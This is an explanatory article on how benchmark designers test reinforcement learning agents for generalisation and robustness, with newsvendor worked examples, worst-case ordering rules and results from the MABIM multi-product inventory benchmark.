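# Testing reinforcement learning agents for generalisation and robustness by changing their training and test contexts

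## Policies, contexts and the two kinds of test

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers usually train agents in simulators, but an agent that scores well there can do badly when conditions change. Benchmark designers therefore vary the conditions and measure how the score changes.

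Suppose a shop trains an agent to order bottled water using last year's sales, when customers bought about 20 bottles a day and rarely fewer than 15 or more than 25. The agent learns to start each day with 25 bottles on the shelf. The shop will run short nearly every day if average sales rise to 30 this year with the same spread. If the average instead stays at 20 but daily sales vary between 0 and 40, the shop will run short only on busy days, and on quiet days it will pay to store unsold water.

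Some benchmark designers call a test with higher average sales a generalisation test, and one with more erratic sales a robustness test. Other researchers use these words quite differently, and their disagreement is easier to follow in terms of the underlying decision problem.

### Decision problems and contexts

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, $(S, A, p, r, \rho)$. $S$ is the set of states; for the shop, a state records how many bottles are on the shelf and how many are on order. $A$ is the set of actions, here the possible order quantities. The transition function $p(y \mid x, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $y$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The reward function $r$ gives the shop's profit, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current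 state and action.

A policy is the rule, learned or hand-written, by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. One run from a starting state to the end, say a simulated year, is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(x_t)\right]$$

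When a problem has no last step, researchers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that the sum of the weighted rewards stays finite.

An MDP already contains randomness: daily sales can vary inside a single one. But it has no way to express that the average or the spread of sales might be different next time. For that, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context $c$, a set of conditions that picks out one MDP from a family:

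$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, \rho^c)$$

The states and actions stay the same across the family, while the context determines the transitions, rewards and starting states. The motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device, which the site may not know.

Hallak and his co-authors left open how the environment picks a context; it could even pick adversarially. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with a distribution $p(c)$. The simulator draws one context from it at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. A policy's score is then its expected return averaged over contexts:

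$$R(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

Researchers can then choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and score the policy on the test set with no further learning. Kirk and colleagues call this setting zero-shot. Test contexts may come from the same distribution as the training contexts (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution).

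In *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management* (2024), Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues treat the context as a list of parameters: the demand distribution, the distribution of delivery times, and the costs of storing stock and of running out. Each product has its own list, so a retailer with hundreds of products faces hundreds of contexts at once.

The context conventionally stays fixed within an episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, argues that this convention suits gravity or the length of a robot's limbs but not a battery's charge, which changes as the robot works.

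Raising the water shop's average sales changes $p^c$, because it changes the probability of each possible state of the shelf tomorrow. Widening the spread of sales changes $p^c$ too. Both are therefore changes of context, and the definition doesn't specify which one tests generalisation and which tests robustness. The people who design the tests make that distinction.

### Policies that see the context and policies that do not

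A context-blind policy $\pi(s)$ chooses an action from the state alone, while a context-aware policy $\pi(s, c)$ also receives the context. Biedenkapp gives a toy case with two contexts and two actions, each numbered 0 or 1, where the reward is 1 if the action and the context differ and 0 otherwise. If both contexts are equally likely, a context-blind policy averages a reward of one half whatever it does, but a context-aware policy can get 1 every time by choosing the action that differs from the context.

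Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Contextualize Me* that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. The proof relies on a state that the agent can reach in two contexts, with a different best action in each. For example, with 12 bottles on the shelf, the shop should order more if tomorrow's customers will want 30 than if they will want 20. A policy that maps each state to one action must be wrong in at least one of those contexts. A policy that does not take the context as an input can still be optimal if the state reveals the context, or if the best action in each state is the same in every context.

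Benjamins and colleagues compared agents on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained one context-blind agent on 64 pole lengths and a separate specialist for each length. The general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, though part of that gap may come from the difficulty of learning 64 tasks together rather than from the missing information. Supplying the context gave mixed results. It helped a simulated walker facing changes in viscosity learn faster and reach a higher final score, but it hardly changed average performance on a pendulum of varying length. Seeing the context can therefore help, but the agent still has to learn to use it.

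Many real agents fall in between, because they can infer the context from experience. Temizöz and colleagues train a single policy that takes the parameters as input. Once the policy is in use, they estimate the parameters from the data so far and feed it the estimates. When a shop runs out of stock, its sales records leave out the demand it couldn't meet, so a naive estimate of demand comes out too low. To correct for this, they use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method for observations that are cut off in this way.

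The information each method receives also affects what a comparison between methods can show. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) labels inventory controllers "blind" if they see only past demand, current stock and orders in transit, and "informed" if they may also use features of the demand context or the demand model. An informed method that plans over several possible futures did best in the benchmark, apart from a reference policy that was given future demand. If a blind learned agent does worse than that planner, the reason may be missing information rather than the learning algorithm.

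### Inventory terms and algorithms

Most of the examples below concern stock. A stock keeping unit, or SKU, is a product that a business tracks separately. The lead time is the number of steps between placing an order and receiving it. Holding cost is the charge for keeping one unit in stock for one step.

Backlog cost is the charge for demand that the shop fails to meet. A backlog usually means that customers wait and the shop serves them later, whereas in a lost sale they go elsewhere. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the word more loosely in MABIM, the main inventory benchmark discussed here, which they present in *A Versatile Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Inventory Management*. They charge the cost on each step's unmet demand, but their update equations carry none of that demand into the next step, so the cost is in effect a penalty for lost sales.

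Operations researchers had good ordering rules long before reinforcement learning. A base-stock policy tops stock up to a fixed level. With a level of 100 and 93 units in stock, it orders 7. An (s, S) policy waits until stock falls to s or below and then orders up to S. With s = 40 and S = 100, it orders nothing at 93 units and 62 at 38 units. Ordering less often saves money when every order carries a fixed fee. People usually set these levels from past demand, so the rules can go out of date just as a learned policy can.

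Three learning algorithms come up repeatedly:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) nudges a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change it.
- IPPO (independent PPO) has several agents each learn with PPO, treating the others as part of the environment.
- QTRAN trains a cooperating team by learning a value for its joint actions and splitting that value into parts from which each agent can choose alone.

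### Why a good training score proves little

For a long time, researchers usually evaluated a reinforcement learning agent in the environment where it had trained. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers have long used a separate test set. Separate tests matter because a policy can earn a high return either by learning something general about its task or by memorising details and coincidences of one environment. Both policies score the same as long as the test repeats those coincidences. Kirk and colleagues point out that when the training and test environments are identical, the difference between training and test return is always zero, however badly the policy has overfitted.

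An ordering agent that sees the date could learn that one particular Tuesday in March was busy. Replaying last year's sales would reward it for memorising that day.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from Atari's Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height shows roughly where the ball is. Agents trained on the game come to rely on the opponent's paddle. Testing on ordinary Pong would not expose this, but the agents' scores fall when the paddle is hidden or moves differently.

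The problem also affects the choice of algorithm. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. They found that picking algorithms by training return leads to the wrong choice when the aim is to perform well under changed conditions. They object that the usual practice assumes, without saying so, that the simulator perfectly matches the place where the agent will work.

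### Two words without a settled meaning

In MABIM, Yang and colleagues test generalisation with entirely new contexts and robustness with noisy ones. In their demand experiments, the shift in demand appears only in the test data, while the noise appears in both the training and test data, so an agent in the robustness experiment has already trained on noisy demand.

Zhao and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They do distinguish parameters that stay put for a whole trial, such as a robot's mass, from noise that arrives at every step. But they then measure both with one quantity, which they call robustness:

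$$\eta_{p_{te}}(\pi^*), \quad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \eta_{p_{tr}}(\pi), \quad p_{te} \neq p_{tr}$$

Here $\eta_p(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the environment's parameters follow the distribution $p$. The definition takes the best policy for the training distribution and measures its return on a different one. The difference can be heavier objects or noise that was absent from training. By this definition, MABIM's generalisation test measures robustness, but its robustness test does not if the noise is the same in training and testing, because $p_{te}$ and $p_{tr}$ are then equal.

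Robust reinforcement learning, a research field of its own, uses the word in yet another sense. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write its goal as

$$\max_\pi \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, U)$$

where $U$ is whatever is uncertain, such as the transitions or the rewards, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of values it might take. The best policy is the one that does best in its own worst case. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) defines the set with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Nothing here requires noise. The set could just as well contain shops with higher average sales.

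Suppose two ordering policies face three equally likely contexts. A lean policy earns 100, 100 and −20, and a cautious one earns 55 in each. The lean policy has the higher average, 60 to 55, but its worst score is −20, against 55 for the cautious policy. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) argues that worst-case analysis is overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. It prefers to average over the same kind of set of contexts, and calls that average generalisation. In this usage, robustness and generalisation differ only in whether one takes the worst score or the average.

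Researchers also disagree about how robustness relates to generalisation. Kirk and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation. Benjamins and colleagues also make robustness a subcategory, but say that the changes are usually small and the aim is to avoid failures on a single task. Xu and colleagues give each its own chapter but acknowledge that the two are "not orthogonal", because coping with noisy observations can count as generalising to states near those in training.

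These definitions mix up the kind of change, whether the agent trained with it, and whether the score is an average or a minimum. From here on, the terms keep those questions apart:

- A mean shift, or gap, changes the average of a context feature and leaves its variance alone.
- Added noise raises the variance and is meant to leave the average unchanged.
- A generalisation test evaluates an agent in contexts that it did not meet in training.
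- A robustness test evaluates how well performance holds up under disturbance, whether or not the agent trained with that disturbance.

Worst-case performance is called robustness. A single experiment can test both generalisation and robustness. An agent that trains on steady sales and is then tested on erratic ones faces both a new context and a disturbance. If it had trained on equally erratic sales, the experiment would test only robustness.

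## What a shift in mean demand and added noise each do to the best policy

The water shop can sell today's leftover bottles tomorrow, so each order affects the next day too. In the simpler newsvendor problem, each order affects only one day. A kiosk orders Q copies of a newspaper before it knows how many customers will come. Each copy costs 2 and sells for 10, and unsold copies are worthless. Daily demand D is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak gave the problem its modern form in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), and Barati and Hu still base one of their benchmark's baselines on its solution.

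In reinforcement learning terms, each day is an episode with a single action. The return is the day's profit, the mean and standard deviation of demand are features of the context, and a context-blind policy is one number, Q. "Training" means finding the order with the highest expected profit for the training demand. A real agent would only get close to this order, but assuming perfect training ensures that any loss below comes from the change of context and not from a failure to learn.

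### Finding the best order

With price p and unit cost c, the expected profit is

$$\Pi(Q) = p\,\mathbb{E}[\min(Q, D)] - cQ$$

The minimum is there because the kiosk can sell neither more copies than it has nor more than customers want. Now consider adding one copy to the order. It costs 2 for certain and brings in 10 only if demand exceeds Q, so it pays as long as the chance of selling it is above 0.2. The kiosk should therefore keep adding copies until it expects to run out on one day in five. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero gives the same answer:

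$$\Pi'(Q) = p\,(1 - F(Q)) - c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(Q^*) = \frac{p-c}{p} = \frac{10-2}{10} = 0.8$$

F(Q) is the probability that demand is no higher than Q, and the fraction on the right is the critical ratio. *A Note on the Inventory Management of High Risk Items* (Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran, 2002) writes it as B/(B + H), where B is the cost of being one unit short and H is the cost of having one too many. For the kiosk, B is the 8 in profit it loses on each missed sale, and H is the 2 it loses on each unsold copy.

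In a normal distribution, the point with 80% of the probability below it lies z = 0.842 standard deviations above the mean. The best order is 100 + 0.842 × 20, or about 117. (The profits below use the unrounded order, 116.83. Whole copies would change them by little more than 1.)

For normal demand, the expected profit of any order, good or bad, is

$$\Pi(Q) = p\mu - cQ - p\sigma\left[\varphi(k) - k\,(1 - \Phi(k))\right], \qquad k = \frac{Q - \mu}{\sigma}$$

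where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The last term is the price times the expected number of missed sales. At the best order, 1 − Φ(k) equals c/p, and the expression shrinks to

$$\Pi^* = (p-c)\mu - p\sigma\varphi(z) = 8 \times 100 - 10 \times 20 \times 0.280 \approx 744$$

Each unit added to mean demand raises the best order by 1 and the best achievable profit by 8. Each unit added to the standard deviation raises the best order by 0.84 but lowers the best achievable profit by 2.8.

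### Raising and lowering the mean

Suppose average demand rises to 140 with the same spread, and the kiosk keeps ordering 117 copies, which was the best order before the shift. It now runs out on 88% of days, but its expected profit rises from 744 to about 922. The best order for the new demand is 157 copies, which has an expected profit of 1,064, so the old order earns about 142 less than the best one. A test that reported only the return would show the rise in profit but not this shortfall.

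Researchers call this shortfall regret. It is the return of the best policy for a context minus the return of the tested policy. Return and regret both rose here because the new context is more profitable. With 117 copies, the kiosk can earn at most 935 a day however many people come, while the best policy earns 8 more for every customer added to the average.

If mean demand falls to 60, the old order earns only 366, about half of what it earned before. The best order, 77 copies, would earn 424, so the regret is 58. This is much less than the 142 after the rise, because each surplus copy wastes only 2, while each copy short forgoes 8. The old policy is therefore further from the best one after the rise, although its returns suggest that it copes well with the rise and badly with the fall.

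Regret also depends on the size of the shift. If the mean rises by 10, 20, 40 or 80, the regret is about 8, 34, 142 or 449. Small errors lose little profit because profit hardly changes close to the best order. For the smaller shifts, regret roughly quadruples each time the shift doubles, while for large shifts it grows by nearly 8 per additional customer. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) contains a lemma in which excess cost grows linearly with the error in the estimated mean. For the kiosk, 8 per copy of error is an upper limit, and regret approaches it only when the error is large. Results from a benchmark that tries only small shifts are therefore a poor guide to regret under large ones.

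### Widening the spread

Now put the mean back to 100 and double the standard deviation to 40. The old order of 117 earns about 677, which is 67 less than before. It would be wrong to blame the policy for all 67. The best order for the noisier demand is about 134 copies, and even that earns only 688. The loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{744 - 677}_{67\ \text{lost}} = \underbrace{744 - 688}_{56\ \text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{688 - 677}_{11\ \text{avoidable}}$$

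The loss has an unavoidable part, which is the fall in what the best policy can earn, and an avoidable part, which is the old policy's regret in the new context. A loss from a shift in mean demand can be split the same way, but the unavoidable part can then be negative. When the mean rose to 140, the best policy could earn 320 more and the old policy's regret was 142, so the total loss was −178.

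| Test demand | Order of 117 earns | Best order | Best order earns | Avoidable loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 20 | 744 | 117 | 744 | 0 |
| Mean 140, standard deviation 20 | 922 | 157 | 1,064 | 142 |
| Mean 60, standard deviation 20 | 366 | 77 | 424 | 58 |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 40 | 677 | 134 | 688 | 11 |

The rise in the mean moved the best order by 40 copies and the added noise moved it by only 17, so the table alone doesn't prove that mean shifts hurt policies more than noise does. A fairer comparison is a rise of 17 in the mean, which gives a regret of 24. That is still about twice the regret from the noise, because profit depends less on the exact order when demand is more erratic.

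How much of the loss is unavoidable depends on what the best policy is allowed to know. In this example it knows the distribution of demand but not tomorrow's number of customers. An oracle that knew the number would order exactly that many copies and earn 800 on average, whether the standard deviation of demand was 20 or 40. The old order earns 56 less than the oracle before the noise is added and 123 less after, but those figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from a poor order and how much from unpredictable demand. The same problem affects any benchmark that scores policies against perfect foresight, as Barati and Hu do when future demand doesn't depend on the policy.

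An avoidable loss of 11 is also hard to measure. On a single noisy day, ordering 134 copies instead of 117 changes the profit by anything from −34 to +135. If a tester ran both orders on the same 365 noisy days, the average difference would have a standard error of nearly 4. The standard error would be much larger if the two orders were run on different days.

### Four combinations of training and test noise

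A designer can add noise to the training data, the test data or both. Here, "clean" demand has a standard deviation of 20 and "noisy" demand has a standard deviation of 40, both with a mean of 100.

| Training | Test | Order | Expected profit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Clean | Clean | 117 | 744 | How well does the policy do in the conditions it trained for? |
| Clean | Noisy | 117 | 677 | How well does it do when noise arrives that it never trained with? |
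| Noisy | Noisy | 134 | 688 | How much can a policy earn under noise after training with it? |
| Noisy | Clean | 134 | 729 | How well does a policy prepared for noise do if the noise never comes? |

The noisy-noisy combination, which Yang and colleagues use in MABIM's demand-noise experiment, is an in-distribution test, like clean-clean. In the kiosk example, even an agent that places the best possible order in each condition would see its profit fall by 56, from 744 in clean-clean to 688 in noisy-noisy. A designer who compared the two results might wrongly report that the learning method is fragile.

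To measure how much the lack of noise in training reduces earnings, the designer has to hold the test fixed and change the training. The two orders earn 677 and 688 on noisy demand, a difference of 11. *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems* (2023) makes this kind of comparison with learned agents, training some without disturbances and others with them.

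On clean demand, the order of 134 earns 15 less than the order of 117 because the kiosk throws away more newspapers. This loss is larger than the gain from ordering 134 on noisy days, so if clean and noisy days were equally likely, the clean-trained order of 117 would earn slightly more on average, about 710 to 708. An agent trained on an even mix of both would order about 123 copies and do better on average than either, earning 741 on clean days and 684 on noisy ones. Whether to train with noise therefore depends on how often the designer expects noise in use, which a score from training and testing with noise does not measure.

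### When demand cannot fall below zero

A normal distribution always gives some probability to negative values, but a kiosk cannot have a negative number of customers. With a mean of 100, the chance of a negative draw is below one in a million at a standard deviation of 20 and 0.6% at a standard deviation of 40. Replacing those draws with zero in the second case would add about 0.8 to the profit of each order, so the difference between the two orders would not change.

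Slow-selling products are another matter. Take a product with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. About 31% of the draws are negative, and if the simulator sets them to zero, average demand becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, D)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = 2 \times 0.691 + 4 \times 0.352 \approx 2.8$$

The cut-off removes the negative values that would have balanced the high ones, so the mean rises by 40%. The standard deviation falls from 4 to about 3. The designer meant to add noise and keep the mean at 2, but has raised the mean and added less noise than planned.

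This also affects the return. At the kiosk's prices, the best order for the cut-off demand is 5.4 units, with an expected profit of about 12.7. If the designer scales the demand down so that it averages 2 again, the best expected profit is only 9.1. More than a quarter of the 12.7 therefore comes from extra demand that the noise added unintentionally. In a benchmark with many products, noise of one fixed size would inflate average demand for slow sellers but barely change it for fast ones. Comparing each product's average demand before and after adding the noise would reveal the problem.

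Some modellers discard negative draws and draw again, which moves the mean further still, to about 4.0 for this product. Halkos and Kevork (2012) show how this changes the best order in *The classical newsvendor model under normal demand with large coefficients of variation*. A buyer who applies the critical ratio to the original normal distribution would order 5.4, its 80% point, but after negative draws are discarded the best order is about 6.4, its 86% point. The error depends on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For critical ratios from 0.3 to 0.95, Halkos and Kevork find the error negligible as long as that coefficient stays below roughly 0.22 to 0.26. The kiosk's clean demand is within this limit at 0.2, and although its noisy demand exceeds it at 0.4, the best order there is still only at the 80.1% point.

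When demand varies widely, the mean and standard deviation may not be enough to choose a sensible order. Gallego and colleagues examined weekly demand for a semiconductor part with a mean of 207 units and a standard deviation of 459. Nearly three quarters of the observations were below 100 units, but a few were above 1,000. Each unit cost $5 and sold for $10, or $3 if left over. The best order for the recorded demand was 100 units, with an expected profit of $63. A buyer who assumed normal demand with the same mean and standard deviation would order 467 units, which gives an expected loss of $291 on the recorded demand.

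More noise can raise or lower the best order. It raises the kiosk's because running out costs more than overstocking. If each copy cost 8 instead of 2, the critical ratio would be 0.2, and doubling the standard deviation would lower the best order from 83 to 66. *Inventory management under highly uncertain demand* (Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran, 2007) shows that for several distributions without negative values, the best stock level first rises and then falls as the standard deviation increases.

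Suppose, for example, that demand is lognormal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. With a mean of 100 and the kiosk's original prices, the best order peaks at about 143 copies when the standard deviation is near 100, and falls to about 90 when it reaches 500. Because the mean is fixed and demand cannot go below zero, a spread that large requires a few days of very high demand and many days of low demand. Stocking up for the few busy days is then no longer profitable. An agent that orders less as the noise increases may therefore be responding correctly.

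### Scarf's worst-case order

In practice, a buyer often has rough estimates of the mean and variance but doesn't know the shape of the distribution. The economist Herbert Scarf addressed this case in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958). His rule looks at every distribution without negative values that has the given mean and variance, finds the lowest expected profit each order could earn among them, and chooses the order for which that lowest profit is highest. This is the worst-case sense of robustness from robust reinforcement learning, with the set of uncertain things narrowed to the shape of demand. The resulting order is

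$$Q_{\text{Scarf}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{H}} - \sqrt{\frac{H}{B}}\right) = 100 + \frac{20}{2}\left(2 - \frac{1}{2}\right) = 115$$

and its expected profit cannot fall below

$$(p-c)\mu - \sigma\sqrt{HB} = 800 - 20 \times 4 = 720$$

The worst case for this order is a demand of 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which has the required mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20. The kiosk sells 90 copies on most days and all 115 on the others, an average of 95, so it earns 950 − 230 = 720 on average. Any other order from 90 to 140 would also earn 720 against this distribution.

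If demand is normal after all, the protective order of 115 copies earns only about 0.2 less than the best order. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, argue that the rule should be judged by the order it recommends, even though critics object that it guards against an unrealistic case in which demand takes just two values. They cite Scarf's finding that the recommended order stays very close to the best one for normal demand when the critical ratio is between 0.05 and 0.95.

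At higher critical ratios, Scarf's order exceeds the order for normal demand. If a newspaper cost the kiosk only 0.10, the critical ratio would be 0.99, the order for normal demand would be 147, and Scarf's would be 198. Das and colleagues connect this difference to heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. Scarf's order is also the best order for a specific heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. The larger order makes sense if the buyer fears occasional huge surges in demand, but it is wasteful if demand is close to normal.

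When demand varies enough, Scarf's rule sets the order to zero. For the kiosk this happens once the standard deviation passes 200, where the guaranteed profit reaches zero. Gallego and colleagues show the benefit and drawback of ordering nothing in an example with different prices, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 200. Scarf's rule again gives an order of zero, so there is no profit or loss. The order based on normal demand loses $474 if demand is in fact lognormal and $6,619 in its worst case. But if demand is lognormal, an order based on that distribution earns $1,806, which is missed under Scarf's rule.

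The guarantee covers only the shape of demand and no longer holds if the mean moves. After the rise to 140, ordering Scarf's 115 copies earns 910, less than the 922 from the order based on normal demand. After the fall to 60, it earns 370, below the guaranteed 720. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) raises this problem, using a year of daily demand for a drinking-water product to illustrate how hard the mean and variance can be to estimate. If estimation error or a shift in demand makes these figures wrong, the order calculated from them may do badly, so a policy that is robust in Scarf's sense can still fail a generalisation test.

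Even correct figures for the moments of demand (the averages of demand, of its square and so on) sometimes guarantee little profit. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) constructs pairs of demand distributions that have the same moments but need completely different orders. For any fraction, however small, there is a pair for which every ordering rule, including a randomised one, earns less than that fraction of the best profit under at least one of the two distributions. The kiosk avoids this problem because its expected profit cannot exceed 800 when mean demand is 100, so Scarf's guaranteed profit of 720 is always at least 90% of the best possible. The guarantee becomes weak only when the spread of demand is much larger relative to the mean and the profit margin.

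## The MABIM inventory benchmark and its results

Unlike the newspaper kiosk, which has one product and starts afresh every morning, a retailer has hundreds of products, keeps unsold stock from day to day, waits for deliveries and runs short of space. In 2023, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia built a simulator of such a retailer, the Multi-Agent Benchmark for Inventory Management (MABIM). They conclude that MABIM measures both generalisation and robustness effectively. Their results support this conclusion better for shifts in demand than for noise, where some of the baseline figures are probably wrong.

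### One day in the simulator

MABIM has a separate agent for every product in every warehouse, so the largest task, with 2,000 products in three warehouses, has 6,000 agents. The warehouses form a chain. The first sells to customers and orders from the second, the second orders from the third, and the last orders from a supplier that never runs out.

MABIM uses real recorded orders as customer demand, so demand can differ between the training and test periods even if no one deliberately adds a difference. Ziegner, Choi and colleagues (2025) reused the dataset in *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and describe it as daily retail demand for 2,778 products over 40 months, with real lead times. Instead of using the recorded orders directly, they turned each product's history into a probability distribution with a mean of 10 and drew daily demand from it at random.

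Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing What Not to Do*, set out the equations for one day. (Five of MABIM's seven authors also worked on this later paper.) For product j in warehouse i on day t, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
D^{t+1}_{i+1,j} &= R^{t}_{i,j} && \text{(replenish)}\\
S^{t}_{i,j} &= \min(D^{t}_{i,j},\, I^{t}_{i,j}) && \text{(sell)}\\
A^{t}_{i,j} &= \sum_{k<t} \mathbb{1}[k + L^{k}_{i,j} = t]\; S^{k}_{i+1,j} && \text{(arrive)}\\
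B^{t}_{i,j} &= \lfloor \gamma^{t}_{i} A^{t}_{i,j} \rfloor, \quad \gamma^{t}_{i} = \min\left(\frac{W_i - \sum_j I^{t}_{i,j}}{\sum_j A^{t}_{i,j}},\, 1\right) && \text{(receive)}\\
I^{t+1}_{i,j} &= I^{t}_{i,j} - S^{t}_{i,j} + B^{t}_{i,j} && \text{(update)}
\end{aligned}$$

1. The agent orders R units, which become demand D on the next warehouse up the chain the following day.
2. The warehouse sells S units, which is either the whole demand or the whole stock I, whichever is smaller.
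3. Goods that the upper warehouse shipped on day k arrive after the lead time L. (The published formula has the shipment of day t here, which looks like a slip.)
4. The warehouse accepts only what fits into its capacity W. Suppose it can hold 100 units and already has 80, and a delivery brings 30 units of one product and 10 of another. Only half the delivery fits, so the warehouse takes 15 of the first product and 5 of the second.
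5. The simulator subtracts the sales from the stock and adds the accepted goods.

The fourth step ties the products together, because an agent that orders too much of its own product takes space away from the others.

The reward has five parts:

$$\text{reward} = \text{sales profit} - \text{order cost} - \text{holding cost} - \text{backlog cost} - \text{excess cost}$$

In the standard settings, each order costs 10, whatever its size. Each unit of unmet demand costs a tenth of its profit margin, and each unit that does not fit in the warehouse costs half its purchase price. Storing a unit costs almost nothing while there is room, but overstocking becomes very expensive once the warehouse is full. Liu and colleagues print a training log in which agents early in training made an average sales profit of 493,648. The simulator deducted 596,131 for excess stock, 58,864 for orders, 50,364 for backlog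 and 391 for holding, which left a loss of 212,102.

### What the agents see and what they control

Each agent observes its product's stock, selling price, purchase cost, holding cost, order cost and lead time, along with the mean and standard deviation of past demand. It also observes some warehouse totals, such as free space and goods in transit. The agents therefore observe many features of the internal context directly, but have to infer the external context from past demand.

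The agents do not choose a number of units to order. They choose a multiple of average demand over the last 21 days:

$$R^{t} = m^{t} \times \frac{1}{21}\sum_{k=1}^{21} D^{t-k}$$

An agent that chooses m = 3 orders 60 units of a product that has sold 20 a day, and 90 units of one that has sold 30 a day. This scaling with past sales matters a lot in the generalisation test.

Yang and colleagues trained IPPO and QTRAN for about five million steps, picked the model that did best on a validation set, and ran it on the test set. They compared the two algorithms with four versions of the classical rules:

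- Fixed base-stock uses levels calculated from the training data and never changes them.
- Recalculated base-stock updates its levels at regular intervals from the demand so far.
- Fixed (s, S) uses the pair of levels that did best for each product on the training data.
- Hindsight (s, S) uses the pair that did best on the test data. No real retailer could use it, since it requires knowing future demand.

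### The tasks and the two demand tests

The standard task has 200 products in a single warehouse with room for 20,000 units. Yang and colleagues list 51 tasks but report results for only 20.

| What varies | Tasks | Tasks with results in the 2023 paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of products (50 to 2,000) and of warehouses (1 to 3) | 18 | 6 |
| Warehouse capacity | 6 | 2 |
| Lead times | 3 | 0 |
| Costs and profit margins | 10 | 0 |
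| Increased or decreased demand | 2 | 0 |
| Gap in demand | 6 | 6 |
| Noise in demand | 6 | 6 |

Yang and colleagues count demand as external context and product features as internal context. Thirteen of the tasks change lead times, costs or margins, but the paper has no results for them. Warehouse capacity is also a feature of the controlled system, and two of the capacity tasks have results. But each of these trains and tests a method on the same small warehouse, so it doesn't measure how well a policy copes when its warehouse shrinks. MABIM's evidence on generalisation and robustness is therefore entirely about demand.

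The categories in the task list are less clear-cut than the two demand experiments suggest. The list labels the three lead-time tasks as robustness tasks, and the tasks with increased or decreased demand as both generalisation and robustness tasks. It puts higher holding costs under competition between products, and higher charges for excess stock under "higher punishment".

The two demand experiments each have six levels, and all twelve tasks use 200 products and one warehouse. The designers add the gap only to the test demand, but they add the noise to both the training and test demand.

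No agent trains on the shifted demand, and none trains on clean demand and is then tested on noisy demand, so the results don't show which losses are avoidable.

### Results when demand shifts

The score is the total profit over the test period divided by the number of products. With 200 products, a score of 9.83k means a total profit of nearly 2 million. In the table below, profits are in thousands, and the figure in brackets is the ratio to the hindsight policy's profit.

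| Gap level | Fixed base-stock | Recalculated base-stock | Fixed (s, S) | IPPO | QTRAN | Hindsight (s, S) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.29 (0.71) | 6.32 (0.72) | 8.18 (0.93) | 9.83 (1.12) | 9.07 (1.03) | 8.81 |
| 1 | 4.60 (0.77) | 4.20 (0.70) | 4.54 (0.76) | 6.89 (1.15) | 4.46 (0.74) | 6.01 |
| 2 | 4.94 (0.51) | 6.26 (0.64) | 4.54 (0.47) | 7.54 (0.77) | 6.88 (0.71) | 9.74 |
| 3 | 4.31 (0.44) | 6.50 (0.66) | −1.96 (−0.20) | 7.75 (0.78) | 6.90 (0.70) | 9.89 |
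| 4 | 4.56 (0.28) | 11.28 (0.69) | −18.66 (−1.14) | 12.66 (0.78) | 9.24 (0.57) | 16.31 |
| 5 | 5.69 (0.30) | 13.21 (0.70) | −18.43 (−0.98) | 14.51 (0.77) | 10.65 (0.57) | 18.74 |
| 6 | 5.48 (0.25) | 15.85 (0.73) | −48.52 (−2.23) | 16.14 (0.74) | 9.68 (0.45) | 21.72 |

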